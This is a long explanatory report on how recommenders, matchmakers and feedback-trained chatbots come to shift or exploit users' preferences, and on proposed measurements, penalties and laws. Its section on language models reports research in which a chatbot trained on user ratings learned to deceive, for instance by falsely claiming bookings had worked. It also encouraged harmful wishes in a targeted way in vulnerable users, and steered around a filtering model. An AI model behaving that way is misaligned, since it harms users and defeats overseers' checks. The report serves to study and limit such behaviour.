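Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can get more reward along this path, but a given system may not have learned it. To decide whether it has, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system exploits user tampering.

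In the simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. It earned one point per click and used a γ of 0.999. There were five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation drew on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, so each article from the other side raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

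Suppose each opposing article multiplies that chance by 1.1. (The real multiplier was random.) A policy that shows the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles averages 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. One that begins with seven right-wing articles averages only 0.7 clicks on those seven, but they raise the chance to its limit. The other 23 recommendations then average 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

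The Q-learning recommender learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on, and for the rest it mostly showed articles from the user's own side. It used the same pattern for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and repeated it with partisan users who were not in its training. Centrists can't become polarized in this simulation, and the recommender showed them what they liked, which is good evidence that the strategy depended on the polarizing effect.

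A much simpler policy got about as much reward as the trained one. It recommended articles at random for the first ten, then kept recommending the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy, even though a policy that didn't aim to polarize did nearly as well. But about a third of the simple policy's random articles come from the opposing side, so it also polarizes partisan users unintentionally, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the reward came from tampering. A policy that never showed opposing articles would have been a better benchmark.

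The result shows what an ordinary learning method does when polarizing users increases engagement. It doesn't show whether polarization has that effect on a real platform, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into their simulation, which they describe as greatly simplified. Their simulated users also never leave, however many articles they dislike. A real person shown hostile political articles for a week might close the app, which would make the second phase of the strategy lose far more engagement.

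No one designed this recommender to polarize users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) studies deliberate manipulation, in which a designer rewards a simulated recommender for moving users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that current methods could achieve it.

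### Hidden incentives in short-sighted systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that setting γ to 0 can fail as a safeguard, even though a system that counts only the next click seems to gain nothing from changing its users. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means that an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like or which people use it, for instance by driving away those who are hard to predict.

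Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if acting on it would improve the learner's performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. To find out what makes a learner start acting on a hidden incentive, they built two very simple tests. In one, a program forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast is zero for both. But whenever it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero in the next round. The program can therefore accept a worse score now to make the first number easier to predict in the next round.

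The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ at 0, the program should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes in the next round, which doesn't count.

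Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning programs. It runs many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but large populations often failed the tests. A copy that happened to cooperate got higher rewards in later rounds, so the selection step kept and copied it.

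Even without a selection step, Q-learning with γ at 0 kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that rarely changes its behavior mostly cooperates right after cooperating, when rewards are high, and mostly defects right after defecting, when rewards are low. Cooperation therefore looks more rewarding in its records than it is in any single round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience. When the two methods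 were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, so weak systems may not be able to exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues note that they built some change into this simulation, so it would have happened under any recommender. They found that selection among short-sighted learners increased the change.

### What repeated A/B tests select

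Companies also select between versions of a product by running A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to two versions and usually keep the one with better results. Activision, for example, has compared matchmaking settings by how many players return within 14 days. Even if a ranking model predicts only the next click, a test like this also measures what happens over the following two weeks.

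In the ten-day example, suppose version A of a feed always shows suitable items. Version B has slightly different ranking weights and shows users with broad tastes narrow content on one day in ten. On the first day, B gets 0.58 units per user and A gets 0.60, so A does better in a one-day test. Over 14 days, B narrows the tastes of about half its users and gets 9.3 units per user, while A gets 8.4, so B does 11% better in a two-week test.

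If the company adopts B and then tries a version that shows narrow content on one day in five, the new version wins another two-week test by 7%. Each model predicts only clicks and each test is reasonable, but a series of such decisions can produce a feed that narrows people's tastes, and the engineers may never learn why the winning versions won.

The incentive depends on people staying in the same group throughout the test. If the company reassigned every user at random each morning, people whose tastes had narrowed under B would be just as likely to spend the next day with A. Both versions would share the gain, but only B would have the daily loss, so A would win. Krueger and colleagues similarly rotated their learning programs among several copies of the environment. Cooperation in the simple tests fell to nearly normal levels, which supports their explanation, but the rotation didn't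 help in the news simulation. Reassigning users daily would also prevent a company from measuring real long-term benefits, such as growing trust in a feed.

Company tests probably select less strongly than population-based training. Krueger and colleagues saw more failures when the population was large and selection was frequent, while a product team may compare only a handful of versions over several weeks. A version can also win on retention because it serves existing tastes better or helps people discover new interests they are glad to have, and the test result doesn't show which of these happened.

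### The win-loss record as a state to arrange

A matchmaker can change a player's state without influencing their opinions. Every match adds a result to the player's record, and the choice of opponent largely sets the odds of that result. In the EOMM paper, a player's churn risk depends on their state when the matchmaker pairs them, so minimizing churn directly rewards the matchmaker for arranging the player's record.

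In a small example from the online appendix by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, players have a 20% chance of quitting after two losses in a row and a 50% chance after three, and a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time. The table shows what happens to a strong player in the next match.

| Losses in a row so far | Opponent | Chance of winning | Chance of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Equal | 50% | 10% |
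| One | Weak | 80% | 4% |
| Two | Equal | 50% | 25% |
| Two | Weak | 80% | 10% |

A matchmaker changes a player's record of results immediately, while any effect on the player's tastes would be slow and uncertain. The gain in engagement also comes quickly, because the player decides whether to continue right after the match. This helps explain why, on the chess data, rules that optimized only for the next match achieved nearly all of the possible gain. A matchmaker can therefore have an incentive to arrange results even if it doesn't plan many matches ahead.

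A target for win rates creates the same kind of incentive. Suppose a company wants every player to win half of every 20 matches, and someone has won seven of the first ten. Equal-skill matchmaking would give this player a 50% chance in each remaining match, for an expected total of 12 wins. To reach the target, the matchmaker has to lower the player's expected wins in the last ten matches to three. Under the Elo formula, it can do this by choosing opponents rated about 147 points higher than the player.

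The developer's account *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?* describes the risk of giving a matchmaker a poorly chosen target. Certain patterns of wins and losses made players more likely to keep playing the same day, while a sudden win after a losing streak often made them less likely to. A matchmaker that simply followed these data would have prolonged losing streaks. The developer calls this "rage retention" and expects it to eventually make players quit for good.

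In Electronic Arts' data, by contrast, players who won after two losses were less likely to leave than those who lost again. Both patterns could be real, because Electronic Arts counted players as having left only if they stayed away for at least seven days. Someone chasing a win may play until they get it, then stop for the night, like the win-stoppers Avoyan and colleagues identified, and still be happier to return the next week. If so, a same-day target and a weekly target would reward opposite treatment of the same player.

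A win-loss record that a matchmaker arranged isn't evidence of a lasting change in the player's preferences. A player who gets an easy win and stays for another hour may value the game as much as before, and the next few results will replace the arranged ones. Among the four routes to a purchase, this is a passing state. Months of well-timed wins might make someone fonder of a game or leave them with a habit, but only their behavior after ordinary matchmaking resumes could show this.

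### Language models trained on user feedback

A language model has many more ways than a recommender to influence the people who rate its output, because it writes its own responses instead of picking from existing items. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot to earn more positive ratings from its users.

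Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose makers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's responses. The researchers then retrained the chatbot to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. The table shows the four settings they used.

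| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
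| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one more than three times as large, developed it too.

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rated it badly. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice. This policy earns the highest ratings, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. Targeting also makes the behavior hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original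 model.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often steered people away from making one, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model was less likely to flag this.

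When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't tell from it whether the chatbot was following a strategy. But training that rewarded only good ratings was enough to produce responses that work as manipulation.

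These experiments are better evidence than the recommender simulations in one respect, because the chatbot began with almost no harmful behavior in most settings and had to find its methods in open-ended language. The recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans had only three options. The experiments are weaker evidence about lasting change, because each conversation had only one or two turns. In most settings, the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had. The advice setting comes closest to the ten-day example, since the chatbot's first message changes what the user does and so affects later ratings. However, the simulated users in that setting always enjoyed the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

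They also tried training over up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That may be right, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that optimizing over more turns makes a chatbot more manipulative.

No real users took part, but Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from human raters led models to mislead those raters about answers to factual and coding questions. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extends this work to language models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences, and describes misalignment that emerges from the competition.

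*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a slower process that it calls preference laundering. Over many conversations, a personalized model might shift a person's wishes in commercially valuable directions and then appear only to serve those wishes. None of the feedback experiments followed anyone long enough to test whether this happens.

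### How much weight the argument can bear

According to the forum post that quotes Russell, a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but current ones probably don't. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, so the gains might be indistinguishable from noise, or tiny compared with the gains from serving people's present tastes. It adds that a recommender can also gain clicks by introducing people to a new YouTube channel, without necessarily changing what they want.

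For a very large platform, noise seems to be the weaker part of this objection. Suppose a small change to the feed raises later use by 0.001 clicks per person per day, while people's daily clicks have a standard deviation of 0.5. A comparison would need about four million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the largest platforms have more than a billion users. But a learning system has a harder task, because it has to identify which of several hundred daily recommendations caused the increase.

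Resistant tastes are a more serious problem for the argument. In the ten-day example, narrow content changes a user with a probability of 50% a day, which is far too high for most real tastes. At 1% a day, the policy needs at least 67 more days before the push pays off. If users can also drift back to broad tastes, pushing narrow content pays in the long run only when

daily chance of drifting back < 1.5 × daily chance of change

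With a 1% chance of change, a narrow taste would have to last more than about 67 days on average. It would have to last even longer if bored or annoyed users tend to leave. So even a system that plans far ahead has little to gain from trying to change tastes that shift slowly and recover quickly.

Many deployed systems also don't plan far ahead. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, but report growing use of methods that optimize long-term engagement, including at YouTube and Meta. A reply to the forum post cites a Facebook paper on choosing notifications with Q-learning, a method designed to plan ahead, but says it's unclear from the paper whether a myopic method would have done as well. Pinterest's ranking system learns from what people do later in the same session, but a session lasts minutes or hours, which is too short for the system to benefit from most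 changes in taste.

A short horizon weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't guarantee that their preferences stay the same. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a long-horizon recommender drew people's tastes toward a single point, and a short-horizon one did the same to a lesser degree. With the short horizon, the shift was a side effect of showing people what they would choose next, since the system wasn't rewarded for changing them.

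For the same reason, we can't tell from a feed's content which incentive produced it. Extreme political posts may appear because they make users easier to satisfy next month or just because they get clicks today. To tell the two apart, researchers could use a test suggested by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. They would train the same system on data in which its selections can't affect users' later behavior, then see whether it still recommends those posts. No study described here has made that comparison on a live platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful or manipulative influence recommenders have on preferences in practice.

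## How to measure and limit unwanted preference shifts

Every feed and matchmaker influences its users. A recommender that picks videos at random still introduces some people to folk music, and a chronological feed favors accounts that post often. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that some systems are useful only because they influence people. A program that chooses math exercises would be worthless if it left students' beliefs about math unchanged. A company can't eliminate influence, so it has to decide which influence is unwanted and reduce that.

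### Four tests of unwanted influence

One test compares users with what they would have become without the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that a policy influences a person's preferences if

P(preferences over time | policy) ≠ P(preferences over time | no action)

This definition allows for people changing on their own, but it treats all departures from their natural course alike. Someone who asks a music service to help them enjoy opera, and comes to love it, may depart as far from that course as someone who gets drawn into conspiracy theories. A system also passes the test if it does nothing to change the course of someone already heading toward an addiction. And "no action" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a rival's feed or no feed at all, and the result depends on which is used.

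Ashton and Franklin would instead consult the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would welcome recipes that slowly changed this taste. A recommender could also ask for consent before showing an item that is predicted to change someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

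This test fails if the system changes the meta-preferences too. In an example from the 2024 paper, Bob never wants to see conspiracy videos. If the system turned him into a believer, he would always want to see them and would be glad he had changed. Whether he approves of the change therefore depends on when the system asks him. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but they accept that a recommender might learn to change them.

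Concealment is another possible test for manipulation, because people can't resist or agree to influence they don't know about, but it misses manipulation that happens openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that a guilt trip is manipulative even when its target sees what is happening. For example, a game might show a crying mascot whenever a player tries to log off. The test would also flag feeds that aren't manipulative, since few people know how any feed ranks its posts. Asking users whether they noticed an influence doesn't reliably show whether it was concealed, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

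Under a test of harm, influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. This test doesn't detect influence that bypasses people's judgment without making them worse off. For example, when a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object, many more people end up registered than if they had to sign up, largely because changing a default takes effort. This does most of them no obvious harm, but some people would object to being influenced this way. Harm is also hard to measure without taking sides. If a feed moves its users to the left politically, people will disagree about whether it has harmed them.

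Bob's case shows that no test is neutral, because the result depends on which version of him is judging. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among a person's past, present and future preferences, and found a flaw in each. A system that always serves the original preferences can lock people into them. If Bob believes in conspiracies when he starts using it, it will keep showing them to him even after he changes his mind. Such a system can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. The system would push him into that life and keep him there.

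Serving a person's final preferences has the opposite problem, because it rewards any influence that ends in the person's approval. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person who could result considers it at least as good as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that standard.

### Predicting and penalizing shifts before launch

The 2022 simulation in which a long-horizon recommender drew people's tastes toward a single point was part of a proposed safety check. Carroll and colleagues designed the check for a company that has records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose:

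1. Learn how preferences change. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. A fixed formula, called the choice model, converts these into the probability that the user picks each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices that users really made.
2. Predict what a new policy would do. The program lets the policy pick a list for a user, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs give a range of future preferences.
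3. Define some safe shifts. The paper uses two: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that random recommendations would cause, which stands in for having no recommender.
4. Penalize departures from the safe shifts while training the policy.

The penalty works by judging each choice from three points of view:

score = value to the user now + value to the user at the start + value to the user after random recommendations

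Suppose a slow song is worth 0.9 to a listener whose taste has shifted, 0.2 to the same listener at the start, and 0.3 to the same listener if their recommendations had been random. These values add up to a score of 1.4. A song worth 0.6 in all three cases scores 1.8, so the penalized system ranks it higher, although the slow song would get more engagement today.

To test the method, the researchers simulated users whose tastes drifted toward those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows results for recommenders trained directly on these simulated users, without a learned model. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

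| Recommender | Value to the user now (engagement) | Value to the user at the start | Value after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely corrected this and cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would agree, given that months of updates at Netflix raised viewing by 0.37%. The reduction is about 8% compared with the ordinary myopic recommender. The penalized system's high total shows that training worked, because the system was trained on that total, but it isn't independent evidence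 that users were better off.

A real company would have to rely on the learned model. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders on users simulated with that model. When tested on the "true" users, the penalized recommender had a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one, but its engagement was 14% lower.

The learned model predicted a total of 7.17 for the unpenalized recommender, more than twice the true figure, while its prediction for the penalized one was nearly right. It ranked the two correctly, so it could help a company choose between them. But a company that approved every policy with a predicted total above 7 would have launched the harmful one. The model may have overestimated the total because a new policy can lead users into situations that the old data barely cover.

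The method also requires an assumed model of how users make choices. In a test, it still worked when that model was moderately wrong, and errors in predicting choices indicated a problem. With real users, those errors are the only warning available, because nobody can directly observe a person's true preferences.

Ashton and Franklin object to using random recommendations as the standard for how preferences change naturally. Even in the simulation, a random feed shifted users' preferences, though toward a different region from the one the other recommenders favored. The penalty would also discourage a recommender from leading someone who hates mushrooms to like them.

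### Removing the credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's reason to change people without deciding which changes are good. They call part of a situation "delicate" if designers can't say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do damage. Political beliefs are an example. The system then gets no credit for any engagement it gains by way of the delicate part:

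ordinary objective = engagement from an action, given the tastes that result from it

path-specific objective = engagement from the same action, given the tastes that a default action would have produced

In the earlier ten-day example, narrow content earned 8 units and suitable items earned 6, because narrow content turned people into heavier users. If the default action leaves tastes broad, a path-specific program scores each day as if the user still had broad tastes. Ten days of narrow content then count for only 4 units, and suitable items score higher over any number of days.

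The program can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while a path-specific program takes the long way and earns 1. But if the person has fallen in by accident, the path-specific program takes the short path. Likewise, a recommender could cater to a new taste that a user picked up from friends.

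Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific scoring in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where selection among short-sighted programs had sped up changes in users' interests. The method slowed those changes with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It couldn't stop them, because even random recommendations shift interests somewhat in this simulation.

The experiment also helps explain why rotating programs among groups of users failed in that simulation. Rotation slowed learning at first, which reduced the shift, but it eventually made the programs more accurate. Accurate programs show people the same topics more often, which changes their interests faster.

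The method depends on a correct causal model of how recommendations, tastes and engagement affect one another, and experiments can't supply all of it. Calculating the path-specific objective over several days requires estimating what would happen if today's session left the user's tastes alone but still had all its other effects on tomorrow's visit. No real user can be in that position, because a real session can affect both, so designers have to rely on assumptions or a simulation for that part of the model.

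Designers also have to decide which user traits count as delicate, meaning that the system should have no incentive to change them. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, arguing that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. A designer who counted compulsive checking as loyalty would leave the system with an incentive to encourage it.

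Removing the incentive is enough only if side effects are usually harmless. If the videos that most interest someone today also radicalize them, a path-specific recommender will still show those videos, even though its objective doesn't reward the radicalization.

### A budget for influence

Instead of removing a motive, a company could limit the amount of change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose measuring the gap at each time t between the preferences they would expect under the system and those they would expect under a baseline. They set two limits:

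gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for total influence over the period, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change. Take Clara, the listener whose preferred tempo starts at 49 and each day moves a tenth of the way toward a slow playlist at 20. Suppose her taste would have stayed at 49 without the service. The gap between her actual taste and 49 is 2.9 points after one day, 10.0 after four and 11.9 after five. If δ is 10, the service has to stop shifting her taste after the fourth day. If it then holds her taste where it is, a budget of 50 runs out on the seventh day.

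The gap measures how far Clara is from the baseline, so δ also limits distance and would allow a jump of 10 points in a single day. A true speed limit would cap how much the gap grows from one day to the next. The budget also counts a lasting change again every day. Even a permanent shift of one point would use up a budget of 50 in 50 days, so B has to suit the length of the period.

Averages can also hide influence. In the earlier playlist example, chance clicks decide whether a listener who starts at 50 ends up near 30 or near 70. The expected taste is still 50, so the measured gap is zero. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, as the 2024 definition of influence does, would reveal the influence.

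Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline. For a teaching program, they suggest comparing its students with those of a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, since the limit would then protect the addiction. The proposal is a starting point for research, and no trial has yet measured its drawbacks. In related work on fairness rules, De Pasquale and colleagues note that enforcing the rules at every recommendation can greatly reduce short-term engagement, while applying a limit over a longer period gives the system more flexibility.

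### Shorter horizons and better signals

Companies can also take a simpler measure that doesn't require a model of anyone's preferences, which is to shorten the system's planning horizon. A system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps to work. In the 2022 simulation, the myopic recommender got 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one, but its choices suited users' original tastes better. Many companies would lose less engagement than that today, because long-horizon methods are still largely experimental, according to De Pasquale and colleagues.

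A short horizon can also make things worse. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less later, and a system with a short horizon optimizes only for the clicks. According to the 2024 paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Quality scores, which rate an item without regard to who is watching, are a more direct remedy. Cunningham and colleagues report how they affected engagement at two companies. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some quality scores for a random group of users. Their feeds delivered about 0.4% more views after a month, but two years later these users were less active than others. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before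 deciding whether to launch it, which is long enough to detect the early drop in engagement from quality scores but too short to detect the later gain.

Platforms can also use surveys to learn what people say they want. In a 15-day test, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Such predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Ranking by surveys can work without reducing engagement. Meta's more recent survey-based ranking of short videos raised engagement by 5.2%.

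Surveys about single videos do little to guard against preference shifts. If a feed has led someone to believe conspiracy theories, they will rate conspiracy videos highly. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. A platform could then compare the first answer with the time people actually spent. But it would have less reason to ask, because many people might request less time. When Allcott and colleagues offered people optional time limits, use fell by 16%.

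### User controls and comparison groups

Controls let people act on these wishes themselves, but few people use them, whether or not the law requires platforms to offer them. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, most companies reported that only a few percent of users use any control other than choosing whom to follow. The default setting has a much larger effect. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

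Switching off engagement ranking is the control whose downside for platforms has been measured best. In 2020, researchers gave some users largely chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If 5% of Facebook users chose such a feed and reacted the same way, total time would fall by about 1%. The loss in revenue could be larger or smaller, depending on how many ads those people see. A chronological feed can also expose users to more bad influence. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual ranking also includes quality scores.

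Companies can learn more by keeping a random group of users off the system for years. Twitter had done this since 2016, and people in its chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If 1% of users were in such a group, the company would lose about 0.4% of its views, a small loss for a permanent comparison. The comparison is imperfect because people in the group still see posts by creators who write for the main algorithm.

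These groups usually measure use. To find preference shifts, a company would also need many survey answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad attitudes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 6,300 people in each group, a sample that only platforms can easily survey.

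*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a study by researchers outside the platforms, recruited 9,386 social media users in 2024 and randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to improve people's knowledge of the news. The study combined records of users' behavior with repeated surveys, and reports that polarization can be reduced without reducing engagement.

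### Publishing the rules of a matchmaker

A company can also publish its matchmaking rules, as Activision did for Call of Duty in 2024. Players learned which factors the matchmaker uses and some details of the skill rating. According to PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*, the rating doesn't directly count support actions such as healing teammates. Publishing the rules doesn't limit influence by itself, and it's unknown whether doing so hurts the company. The platforms at the 2023 workshop had no strong evidence that transparency affects retention.

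Changing the rules has a measured downside, since most players became less likely to return under looser skill matching. (GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* also reports that the quit rate rose by 80%, but that figure appears to be the share of players who quit more often, not the size of the increase.) In an earlier test that protected only the weakest quarter of players, people also reported having less fun, according to Game Developer's *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place*.

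The Call of Duty series changed course despite Activision's own results. PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch* reports that Treyarch, the studio behind a later game in the series, announced "minimal skill consideration" as the default after trying it in a public test. Many players had asked for this, so what players say they want may differ from what keeps them playing, as can also happen with a feed.

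GamesRadar's *Chatter over Call of Duty* describes how a player soon tested the new rule by comparing an experienced account with a new one. About one match in ten on the experienced account had a connection delay of around 20 milliseconds, compared with eight in ten on the new account. He concluded that the matchmaker sometimes puts skill ahead of connection quality. If each figure comes from ten matches, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But the accounts may have differed in other ways, such as special treatment for beginners, and "minimal" doesn't mean zero. If Treyarch had published a number, such as how much extra delay the matchmaker accepts for a closer skill match, a larger version of this test could have confirmed or refuted it.

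## What the law restricts

Activision published its matchmaking rules voluntarily. Laws on feeds and games mostly govern what a company tells its users, which settings it offers and what it sells. Only a few restrict how a system picks a post or an opponent.

### China's ban on models that lead to overspending

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on March 1, 2022, are among the broadest rules on selection itself. The OECD's database of AI policies still listed them in December 2025 as *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2025). In DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 8 forbids models that violate the law or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption".

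Because this ban applies to the model, an on-screen warning or an off switch wouldn't make a prohibited model legal. The provisions don't define addiction or excessive consumption, and it's unclear whether the company has to intend them. If intent is necessary, the ban wouldn't cover a system that came to encourage overspending through A/B tests without anyone intending it. If effects are enough, the authorities would have to estimate what people would have spent without the system.

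Other articles are easier to apply. Companies must publish the purposes and main workings of their algorithms and let users turn off personalized recommendations. They may not use recommendations to lead minors into online addiction, or set unreasonably different prices based on people's buying habits.

It is less clear whether the provisions cover matchmakers. They apply to algorithms that provide information to users, including "dispatching and decision-making" types. A matchmaker dispatches players, but it is not obvious that assigning a player an opponent counts as providing information.

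The fines are small. Unless another law sets the penalty, a company that breaks Article 8 gets a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities must also fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and temporarily suspend the service's information updates. A game that earned an extra $30 million a year from its choice of opponents would make back the maximum fine in about four hours, but the suspension could be far more expensive.

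### Europe's rules on feeds and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates most feeds through disclosure and choice. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither article limits what a recommender system can be designed to maximize. A platform that ranks videos by predicted watch time can keep doing so if it discloses this, and its feed without profiling could show everyone the same gripping videos.

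Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act can apply to how platforms select content. They require the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose, including to users' physical and mental well-being, and to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the recommender. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these articles, preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It cited the highly personalized recommender, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. To prove such a case, the Commission has to show that the company handled a risk inadequately, but not that any particular user's tastes changed.

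The Commission's guidelines recommend that platforms give children's explicit signals priority over their behavior when ranking content, according to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In economists' terms, this favors stated preferences over revealed ones. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors well enough.

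The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation outright, and this ban has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
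4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

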